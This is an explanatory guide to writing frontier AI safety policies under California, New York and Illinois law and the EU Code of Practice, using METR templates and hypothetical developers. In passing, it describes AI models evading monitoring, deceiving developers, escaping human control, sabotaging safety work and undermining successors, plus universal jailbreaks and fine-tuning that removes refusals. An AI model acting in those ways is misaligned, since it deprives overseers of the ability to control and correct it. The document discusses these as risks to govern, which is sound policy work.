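A model can exceed the compute threshold after its main training, because all three states also count the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and getting feedback on the results. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the state laws apply.

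The simple formula gives too low a figure for reinforcement learning if a company counts only the tokens the model learned from. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and learns from only some of them. Writing an answer takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, compared with six for training, but the number of tokens can be very large.

It is also harder to tell whether the rules apply to a company that builds on someone else's model. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The resulting model is over the threshold because the original training run counts towards its total. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and this company used only a hundredth of the threshold, so on the natural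 reading it is not a frontier developer. The Illinois bill omits those words, so that reading is less secure there.

In the EU, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a rough rule for this case. A company that modifies another's model generally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Here that would be 4 × 10^25, far more than the company used. Neither the states nor the EU would require a safety policy from the company, even if its fine-tuning had removed the model's refusals or taught it something dangerous.

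Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and it can produce a strong model cheaply. New York's original act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Neither the final text nor California's law has such a clause, so a distilled model seems to count in those states only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, even when it can do nearly everything the larger model can. The EU's approach is a little wider, because a recital of the AI Act includes the generation of synthetic training data in the compute total.

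The remaining gap is capable models trained with less compute. A model with 35 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens comes to 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below every threshold in the table, regardless of its capabilities. DeepSeek's models were below the American threshold in late 2025. California's legislators wrote in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may be needed then, but they wanted to avoid burdening those companies now.

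The EU has a partial remedy. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 floating-point operations, and a provider whose model is above that threshold can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk. The EU therefore treats compute as a presumption that officials can depart from, while the three states treat it as decisive.

### Proposals to change the tests

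Under California's law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026. Any change to the law would be up to the legislature.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out criteria for the review that partly conflict. The definitions should keep up with the technology, but a company should also be able to tell before training whether it will be covered, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. A capability test would cover strong models trained with little compute, but nobody could apply it until the model existed, and the result would depend on how hard the testers tried. Compute is a cruder measure, but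 a company can calculate it quickly. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the compute threshold and let officials add particular models below it, as the Commission can.

New York's AI office must also publish a yearly report from January 2028, including any changes it recommends to the state's act. The agency in Illinois must do the same for its state's law from January 2029.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on carrying out California's SB 53. They say that choosing which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. This seems to be because they see the law as a way to produce evidence about those risks, which governments can use to write better rules later. A developer that doesn't meet the law's tests for coverage has no duty to supply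 that evidence, so if the most worrying models come from such developers, the state will learn about those models last.

Mondaq reports that a Trump administration executive order set up a voluntary federal scheme for frontier models. The order contains no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose which models to include, according to the same report. The director could include a distilled or unusually efficient model without a new law, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether their models were covered. If Congress or a federal regulator adopts a legal definition, California's department must align its recommendations with it, as far as that fits the purposes of the state's law.

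## What the rules require the document to contain

California requires a large frontier developer to describe its approach to ten topics in its frontier AI framework. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 on published documents, lists them. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what the company writes, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. The company only has to explain whether and how it deals with catastrophic risks.

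An entry with very little detail might therefore satisfy the statute. A more useful test for outsiders is whether a reader could later tell if the company had not followed the entry.

All three state laws define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

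- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A hacker who uses a model as an assistant and directs it closely seems to fall outside this definition. So does a model that only repeats information people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

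### California's ten topics

The list begins with national standards, international standards and industry best practices. The developer should name each one it uses and say which part of its framework follows it. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a list of components for frontier safety policies, which covers identifying, testing for and reducing risks, and governing the process. Tarn, the hypothetical start-up, could not determine from any of these whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, so naming them achieves little by itself.

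Under thresholds, the company should describe the level of ability that would worry it for each kind of catastrophic risk, and the tests it uses to check whether a model has reached that level. The statute permits several tiers but doesn't require thresholds to be numerical or even measurable. Tarn could probably comply by writing that it is concerned about models that would meaningfully help a weapons programme, but it would be much better to say what counts as meaningful help and which test result would show it.

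The entry on mitigations must link them to the thresholds, because the company has to explain how it applies mitigations "based on the results" of its assessments. A general list of content filters and account bans doesn't do this. An entry is sufficient if it states, for each threshold, which safeguards the company will apply when a model crosses it.

The company must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". It should state who conducts this review and what they can decide. The law doesn't define extensive use, so the company should define it. Tarn might count any model that more than fifty employees use or that writes code for training its successor. This topic doesn't require a company to say when it would refuse to deploy a model.

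Outside evaluators may assess what a model could do, test whether its safeguards hold, or both. A good entry states which risks they will examine, how long before release, with what access, and how the company will respond to unfavorable findings. A company could instead write that it uses no outside evaluators. It would then have to disclose this again at each release, because a large developer's transparency report must state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

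The company should explain what would lead it to revise the framework and how it decides that a released model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Without a clear rule, a company could present a much stronger model as a minor update. Tarn could commit to publishing a new report whenever further training raises a model's score on a dangerous-capability test by more than a stated amount, or whenever Tarn gives the model a powerful new tool.

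The security topic covers only unreleased weights, so it does not restrict a developer that chooses to publish them. It covers theft and tampering by both employees and outsiders. The entry should state which attackers the company expects to withstand and what its main defences are. California lets a developer redact details that would help an attacker if the developer keeps the full text for five years and describes, as far as it safely can, what it removed and why.

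The company has to plan how it would respond to the events that the law defines as critical safety incidents. Stolen or altered weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is injured, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Staff would notice a theft and a deceptive model in different ways, so the incident response entry should cover how they would detect each type of incident, who would take charge, and whether that person could shut off a model without waiting for approval.

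The entry on internal governance should name the post responsible for carrying out the framework, describe how problems reach the board, and say what happens when a team departs from the rules.

The last topic is risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The company should state which work the models do unsupervised, which systems they can reach, and how it would notice one evading its monitors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that legislators removed an earlier requirement to publish risk assessments for models used internally. The state now receives summaries in confidence, so the framework may contain the only public account of how the company handles this risk.

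### How New York and Illinois differ

The framework language in New York's final act is nearly the same as California's, though the law firm Wiley describes it as the same. The ten topics match, but the opening instruction is stricter in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill as introduced in January. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California requires a description of how the company "approaches" them. A company that has barely begun to work on a problem could describe its approach, but would find it harder to describe in detail how it handles the problem. The bill's findings also state that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information, and call for standardised disclosures. A vague entry is therefore probably riskier in New York.

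Illinois repeats California's list and its looser verb. It mainly adds a yearly independent audit, which no other state requires. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The audit should affect how companies write the document, because an auditor can hardly check a promise to test models "as appropriate". Tarn would do better to promise a specific test at a specific stage and keep the records.

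Illinois also requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them real power. So the governance entry needs more substance in Illinois than in California. But the auditor checks only whether the company complied with the law, which doesn't require the company's thresholds to be sensible.

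Lawyers differ on how far the states have diverged. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's description is more accurate for the contents of the framework, because a framework detailed enough for New York and precise enough for an auditor in Illinois will also satisfy California.

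### What the EU Code requires

The EU's requirements are longer and more specific. They are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk. A company that signs the Code must assess four risks for every model the chapter covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
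- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. The American definition of catastrophic risk omits manipulation. The Code also covers more cyberattack risks, since it includes models that make it much easier for human attackers to succeed.

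For each of the four risks, Measure 4.1 requires systemic risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds. The company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. If a new model reaches the highest tier, the company must add another above it. This prevents the policy from running out of thresholds as models improve, as could happen under the American laws. The framework must also outline the safeguards that each tier requires.

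The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If so, it may proceed. If not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before proceeding. California requires the company to describe its review, but doesn't forbid it to proceed after a bad result.

Every acceptance decision must include a safety margin to allow for the ways the assessment could be wrong. The testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, the model may improve after the test, or someone may get around the safeguards. Suppose Tarn's tier for cyber offence begins where a model can solve, half the time, problems that take a human expert eight hours. Tarn-2 can solve five-hour problems at that rate. If Tarn thinks that better elicitation could raise this by half, and that new tools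 could raise the result by a further fifth after release, it should plan for 5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 9 hours and treat the tier as reached. The Code requires the company to consider these sources of error but sets no figures for them.

The framework must also include a forecast of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties. These forecasts are likely to be poor, but they have some value because a company that expects to reach a higher tier next year has little excuse for having no safeguards ready. None of the three state laws requires a forecast.

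Finally, the company must state when during a model's development it will run quick, lighter tests, whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, who is responsible for each part of the work, and how it will update the framework.

For each model, the company gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report containing the evidence for its decision to proceed. The company must explain why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model is at its most capable. The report must describe how the company ran and scored each relevant evaluation and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Officials can use these samples to check whether a low score reflects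 a weak model or a badly run test. An American transparency report contains only summaries of the assessments and their results.

The Code also prescribes some methods. Independent outside evaluators must test the model unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. Security must at least withstand insiders and an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The chapter lists defences, such as encrypting stored weights and checking at least every six months who has access, though a company can substitute others that achieve the same purpose. A developer behind the frontier may be exempt from the security commitment, which doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

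### Describing an approach or following prescribed steps

The American laws require a company to describe its own approach and then keep to it. The Code also prescribes the steps.

California's SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill to regulate the same kind of model, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 sought to implement their recommendations. Legislators narrowed SB 53 further as it moved through the legislature, for instance by dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

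There is a good case for the lighter design. Researchers still disagree about how to test for dangerous abilities, and a legislature that required a particular method in 2025 could easily have chosen a poor one. If companies publish different approaches, others can compare them and copy what works. Complying also takes little work for a company that already has a considered practice, because it mainly has to write that practice down.

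The rules let a company decide how demanding its own obligations will be, which is their weakness. It could comply with the law by following a framework whose threshold is so high that no model will reach it for years, while a more careful company that promises more takes on more legal risk.

The Code makes this harder, because a signatory can't leave out a difficult risk and must justify its tiers. But the company still chooses the tiers and the size of the safety margin, and the Code doesn't set a level of acceptable risk. A bad justification harms the company only if someone at the AI Office recognises it as bad. The experts who led the chapter's drafting recommended expanding the office's safety unit to 100 staff and reviewing the text regularly, such as every two years, to keep up with the technology. Companies also face some uncertainty, because the Code often requires the "state of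 the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, so a method that was good enough last year may not be this year.

The Code's design seems better for the public if the AI Office has enough staff to examine what companies send it. The design is also more helpful to late adopters, which may not yet know what a safety policy should cover.

### Whether one document can satisfy every rule

The table compares the four sources using a single list of contents. New York has the same requirements as California, but in greater detail.

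| Contents | Seoul commitments | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practice | Take them into account | Describe how the framework incorporates them | Same as California | Be at least state of the art |
| Risks covered | Severe risks | Catastrophic risk of three kinds | Same | Four fixed risks, plus any others found |
| Thresholds | Set them and explain the choice | Describe them and how the company assesses them | Same | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached |
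| Safeguards | Explain how they keep risk below the thresholds | Describe how they follow from assessments | Same | Outline those needed at each tier |
| Decision to proceed | Don't develop or deploy if safeguards can't keep risk below the thresholds | Describe the review before deployment or extensive internal use | Same | Proceed only if risk is acceptable |
| Safety margin | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |
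| Forecast of higher tiers | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Outside evaluators | Explain their part, if any | Describe their use | Same, plus a yearly audit | Required, with exceptions |
| Updating | Keep governance under review | Describe triggers; review yearly | Same | Describe the process; assess at least yearly |
| Security of weights | Invest in it | Describe it for unreleased weights | Same | Set a security goal and adopt listed defences or equivalents |
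| Incident response | Say what happens if a model crosses a threshold | Describe it | Same | Track, investigate and report serious incidents |
| Internal governance | Assign roles and resources | Describe it | Same; the auditor assesses internal controls | Assign responsibility at every level |
| Internal use | No separate entry | Describe how the company manages the risk | Same | Included in the assessment of a model's use |
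| Report on each model | Report publicly on implementation | Public transparency report | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Detailed report to the AI Office |

A single framework can cover all of this. It is sensible to start from the Code and add what the American laws require separately: the standards the company uses, how it defines extensive internal use, when it counts a model as substantially modified, and the crimes a model might commit without oversight. This framework would also meet the Seoul commitments. One that met only California's minimum might not, because it could omit the promise, as Freshfields summarises it, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below its thresholds.

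The company will probably need two versions of the framework. The AI Office must receive the whole framework without redactions, while the public version must cover all ten topics in enough detail to satisfy the American laws. The Code requires only a public summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The reports on individual models are separate documents.

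Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance in the United States. Illinois lets a company comply by following designated federal rules instead of the state's own, but doesn't extend this to foreign rules. The company can reuse its European text but must still check it against each state's list of required contents.

Combining everything also carries a risk, because California can try to enforce any promise in a company's legal framework. A cautious company could keep the purely European material in an annex and state that the annex is not part of its frontier AI framework.

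### METR's example framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document might look like. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and put it in the public domain, so a company can copy whole passages. It follows the order of the Code, covering risk identification, tiers, safeguards, evaluations, monitoring, model reports, responsibility, incidents and updates.

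A model reaches the sample tier for cyber offence when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of users who want advanced cyber abilities, monitor for criminal use, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Like this sample, a good entry needs to specify an ability, a measurement and a deadline for each safeguard.

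METR had more trouble measuring biological and chemical risk directly. The tier for this risk covers a model that would significantly raise a non-expert's chance of making a weapon that kills more than 100 people. In practice, METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it scores about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, three 2025 models whose developers had already adopted stronger safeguards as a precaution. Before releasing a model in this tier, the company must verify that thousands of hours of attempts haven't produced a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards. It may not release the model's weights.

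Loss of control has two tiers. One begins when a model can complete, with 50% reliability, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or can more than double researchers' speed. The other covers a model that could sabotage the company's own safety work, for example by undermining its security or by making a successor model misaligned without detection.

METR warns that the example may not fully meet the Code and that the sample safeguards may be insufficient for their tiers. A company that copies it in late 2026 also has to make some changes, partly because METR last revised the text in August 2025, before California had settled its list of topics. The example's figure of 100 deaths is higher than the states' threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under state law without reaching METR's tier. The tier also excludes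 radiological and nuclear weapons. METR gives reasons for this, but the Code and the state laws both name those weapons, so a company that keeps the exclusion should include its own explanation. Any company whose models have already reached one of the sample tiers must write a higher one.

METR provides no tier for harmful manipulation, only a note that the developer should define a measurable one. The Code requires companies to include one, so a newcomer will have to write it without a sample to copy.

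## Writing a first policy for a developer behind the frontier

A company whose models are well behind the leading ones can start with a much shorter document than the framework above. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for such a company, with blanks for scores, names and intervals. It covers three dangers: help with chemical or biological weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and automation of AI research at a speed that safety work can't match. According to METR's *Published company policies*, its drafts are "illustrative only" and not recommendations, and METR is willing to talk to developers considering a policy. The template doesn't follow any law's list of required contents, so a company covered by the EU Code or the state laws has to add anything they require that the template lacks.

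### Pre-frontier measures

METR divides the policy into pre-frontier measures, which apply from the day of publication, and frontier measures, which the company holds in reserve. Under the pre-frontier measures, the company treats a model as safe to develop and deploy, at least as regards catastrophes, if three conditions hold:

- the model scores below a set limit on every listed test of general ability;
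- it scores below a set limit on every listed test related to a hazard, such as troubleshooting laboratory protocols or finding security flaws in code;
- the company hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any of these conditions fails, the frontier measures take effect immediately. The condition on training data exists because a model trained on genetic sequences could be dangerous even if it does badly on written questions. METR explains "specially trained" only as more than is typical for a large language model, so the company should write its own definition. The definition could cover any dataset the company added for its chemical or biological content.

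A low score is convenient for the company, so testers have little reason to try hard. For tests in which the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, the template therefore has the company try several software set-ups, train the model to use tools, and read the transcripts for simple failures. Small choices can change the result, so a company could stay under its own limits by accident. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that scores on CAISI's maths tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

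The company must also forecast when its models will cross the limits. It tests smaller models, fits a scaling law (a curve relating score to training compute), and uses it to estimate how much compute would take a model over each limit. A named person or team periodically gives these forecasts to the chief executive and the staff, and warns them if a model is about to cross a limit. An outside auditor receives the scores and forecasts every three to six months. When a model reaches a limit, the same person or team tells the chief executive, the auditor and the wider organisation that the frontier measures now apply. The company publishes the scores whenever it releases a model.

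The pre-frontier measures don't include protection for the weights or safeguards on use. That is defensible for a weak model, but a company that does only what the template requires may have almost no security when it crosses a limit.

### Frontier measures

Once the frontier measures apply, the company must determine whether the model has a dangerous ability. It chooses tasks that a person would have to complete in order to do the dangerous thing, and tries to show that the model can't do them. METR expects the testers to put in as much effort as an attacker who had the full weights, which could include training the model to attempt harmful tasks. If the model still fails, the company can rule the ability out. The company can sometimes skip these tests by showing that its model is weaker overall than another model whose results are already public, which should be easier for a company starting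 now than for one that started in 2023.

The company then writes a report that includes a safety case for further training, an argument for how much more it can scale up before a model might need protections it doesn't have. An internal committee and an outside organisation decide together which abilities the company can rule out. The company publishes the report, with redactions if necessary, within two weeks of both approving it and putting the model on sale.

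The developer has to repeat this evaluation for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated, and at least every six months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations and then finds a method that gets the same result from half the computation. A successor trained by this method with 6 × 10^24 operations has four times the effective compute, although it used twice as many operations. The six-month rule is for models that improve through better prompts, tools or fine-tuning, with very little new training.

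The protections depend on the hazard. If the company can't rule out that its model could help with chemical or biological weapons, it needs security that would stop most cybercriminals and insiders from stealing the weights, and safeguards that deny attackers any meaningful help. For cyberattacks, it must study whether the likely damage is disproportionate to the benefit for defenders. For automated AI research, its security must withstand the top-priority operations of state hackers, which is far beyond what any small company can do.

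The company may not deploy a model until it has confirmed that its security matches the model's abilities. If it can't confirm this within four weeks of starting the evaluation, it must halt frontier development until it can. Four weeks is very little time for a company that has never protected its weights, so it will avoid a halt only if it acted on its forecasts months earlier. METR warns that this half of the template may not be adequate for developers of the most advanced models.

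### A worked draft

Tarn, the start-up in the earlier examples, has signed the EU Code and needs the fuller framework. Beck is a smaller hypothetical company that plans to train its first model, Beck-1, with 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below every legal threshold.

Beck has to choose the limits itself. METR wants the general limits to be conservatively below the scores of the best models of early 2024, and the hazard limits to be significantly below the scores of both human experts and the reference models. For ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, the template lists scores of 79% for human experts, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for GPT-4o. Beck sets its limit at 50% and chooses the remaining limits in the same way.

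| Test | Subject | Reference scores in the template | Beck's limit | Beck-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | GPT-4o 85.7%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3% | 80% | 76% |
| MATH | Mathematics | Grok 2 76.1%; GPT-4o 76.6% | 70% | 64% |
| HumanEval | Programming | GPT-4o 91.0% | 85% | 80% |
| ProtocolQA | Laboratory protocols | GPT-4o 57.4%; o1-preview 73.1%; human experts 79% | 50% | 54% |
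| BioLP-Bench | Laboratory protocols | GPT-4o 20%; o1 33%; average expert 38.4% | 15% | 12% |
| eyeballvul | Security flaws in code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1%; Claude 3 Opus 14.1% | 10% | 6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming, as a sign of AI research ability | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% | 40% | 31% |

Beck-1 meets the general condition because it is under all three general limits. It fails the hazard condition because it scored 54% on ProtocolQA, even though that is 25 points below the human experts. Its other hazard scores are low, but the template doesn't average scores, so they don't offset this one. Beck must tell its chief executive, auditor and staff that the frontier measures apply.

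Beck should have anticipated this. Before the main run, it trained two small models, which scored 34% with 10^23 operations and 44% with 10^24, a gain of 10 points for each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, a model would reach 50% at about 4 × 10^24 operations, and Beck-1 would score 44 + 10 × log₁₀(3), or about 49%. That forecast was only one point under the limit, which was close enough to justify warning the chief executive. It was also five points too low, and two results were too few to estimate how wrong it might be.

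Chance also affects the measured score. On a 100-question test, a score near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. A model that would average 54% over many such tests would score below 50% on about one attempt in five. Beck could allow for this by adding one standard error to each score before comparing it with the limit. It should also state in the policy that it won't repeat a test just to get a score below the limit.

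This may well be a false alarm. Beck-1 is weaker overall than GPT-4o, so Beck might be able to rule out a dangerous ability by comparison if the published evaluations of GPT-4o support that conclusion. Beck would still have to confirm its security within four weeks and repeat the evaluation every six months.

### Replacing the 2024 scores

The human scores in the template are still useful, but the model scores are badly out of date. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that four models, including OpenAI's small o4-mini, beat the human experts on BioLP-Bench. Almost any competent new model would now exceed limits set a little below GPT-4o.

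xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has more recent scores, which xAI measured without its usual safeguards. Grok 4.6 got 80.7% on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory skills, up from 71.1% for Grok 4.5. But on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, its score fell from 87.0% to 79.6%. (That is almost the same number as the human experts' 79%, but theirs is for the multiple-choice version, so the two aren't comparable.) A newer model can evidently do much better on one biology test and much worse on a closely related one, so Beck shouldn't rely on a single test. xAI concluded that Grok 4.6 was still below its own safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge.

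Some popular tests no longer distinguish between strong models. CAISI tested five models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and all scored between 90% and 96%. Beck could still use such a test to confirm that a model is weak, but not to set a limit close to where the danger begins, because models of very different ability get nearly the same score at that level. ExploitBench, on which models build attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, currently distinguishes between them better. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

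A single index is a more practical measure of general ability than a list of tests that go out of date at different times. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4o scores 129.4 on it, Claude Opus 4 143.4, GPT-5 150.0 and GPT-5.5 158.2.

If Beck were writing its policy from scratch in December 2026, it could use these limits:

| Test | Beck's limit | Scores for comparison | Beck-1 |
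|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 140 | Claude Opus 4 143.4; GPT-5.5 158.2 | 124 |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 65% | o1-preview 73.1%; human experts 79% | 54% |
| ExploitBench | 10% | GLM-5.2 21.4%; GPT-5.5 40.7% | 2% |
| MLE-bench Lite (machine-learning engineering) | 80% of what gpt-oss-120b scores | Beck tests gpt-oss-120b itself | 50% of what gpt-oss-120b scores |

The index limit of 140 is just below the range Epoch AI considers plausible for Claude Opus 4, which is 140.4 to 150.4. Claude Opus 4 is one of the models that mark the biological tier in METR's later example framework. The new ProtocolQA limit is looser than the old one but still below o1-preview's score. According to METR, OpenAI placed o1-preview at medium risk because it could help experts plan to reproduce known biological threats.

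Evaluators often use different prompts, tools and budgets, which makes published scores hard to compare. The last row avoids this problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model that scores 140.8 on the index, close to Beck's limit. Beck can download it and run it on any test under the same conditions as its own model.

Beck-1 is under all the new limits and would stay in the pre-frontier tier. A model's tier can therefore depend on the limits a company writes in the blanks, and a company could abuse this. Under METR's template, a committee can change a limit if it approves the change two weeks in advance and publishes it with a changelog. An outsider should check whether the company raised a limit shortly after one of its models exceeded it.

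A company that exceeds these limits can use existing biology tests. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do computer-based biological work that used to require experienced biologists. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, publishes scores for this and other tests on a dashboard, using the same configuration for each model. It also calculates a biology index by Epoch AI's method, and that index would make a good second limit.

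### How long a fast follower could stay in the lighter tier

Beck is very far behind the frontier. Most companies described as behind it are much closer, and the best evidence of how close comes from open-weight models, because anyone can test them.

| Evaluator | Date | What it compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
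| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates probably understate the lag in general ability. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 on a private software test, although Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 above that level. Epoch AI's own figures also allow for a longer lag. The average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. For cyber ability, the estimates may overstate the lag, since AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on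 Cyber?* cautions that its testers didn't try every way of improving the open models' performance.

None of this makes much difference to a fast follower, which leaves the lighter tier soon after the leaders cross the limit of 140. The leaders had crossed it by January 2025, when OpenAI's o3-mini scored 141.6 on the index. A company four months behind would have crossed it around the end of May, and DeepSeek's updated R1, released on 28 May 2025, scores 142.2. A company eight months behind would have crossed it by the autumn. A company would have to be nearly two years behind the leaders to still be under 140 in December 2026.

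So the lighter tier is of no use to a fast follower today, and even a well-chosen limit would have given it only a few extra months. A fast follower should write the frontier measures first. The tier still makes sense for a company like Beck. Going by GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the leading score has lately risen by roughly a point a month, so if Beck's score rises at the same rate, it will reach the limit of 140 in about 16 months. Beck would lose all of that time if it built on another developer's model such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scores 151.6.

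A model trained with a low compute budget can also exceed the limit of 140. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b both do, and Epoch AI estimates that the developers used 4.0 × 10^24 and 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train them, not much more than Beck used.

I'm not convinced that developers should skip the tests below a much higher limit, perhaps 150. The argument for doing so is that anyone can already download a model as strong as Kimi K2.6, so another company's model of similar strength might add little danger. But two models with the same general score can differ a great deal on a particular hazard. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that open-weight models score notably lower than closed ones in biology but about the same in other areas of risk. A newcomer's model with an ordinary general score could therefore be the first downloadable one that is good at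 biology. Followers' models can also already do damage. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

METR was therefore right to use fixed limits, even though the numbers are out of date. If the limit were "six months behind the best model", a company that always stayed seven months behind would never leave the lighter tier, however dangerous its models became. A company that publishes its weights should set its limits lower still. Repeating the tests every six months helps it very little, because it can't recall a released model.

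Companies under the EU Code can also reduce their testing by comparing a new model with an older one instead of with a fixed score. In its later example framework, METR lets a developer run lighter tests for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been on the market before 10 July 2025 or have passed a full assessment under the Code, and the developer must know it well. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on light tests and must raise no new risk scenarios. A newcomer has no older models of its own, so its reference would have to be an open-weight model whose developer has also disclosed how it was trained. If the reference later turns out to be unsafe, the new model's developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment.

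### What the first version needs

On the day of publication, a company behind the frontier should have these things in the document:

- the post responsible for the tests, and the person who can stop a release;
- the hazards it covers, with a test and a filled-in limit for each;
- the prompts, tools and effort used in testing, so that someone else could repeat it;
- the current model's scores and the forecast for the next one;
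- the dates or amounts of compute at which it will test again;
- what happens when a model crosses a limit, including what stops and who is told;
- basic protection for the weights, which METR's template leaves out of the lighter tier;
- a way for staff to report breaches, anonymously if they wish;
- a changelog and a date for the next review.

A developer that copies a typical policy will miss parts of this list. METR found that all twelve published policies cover accountability and updates, and eleven cover weight security. But only nine specify the timing of evaluations, and fewer still commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities.

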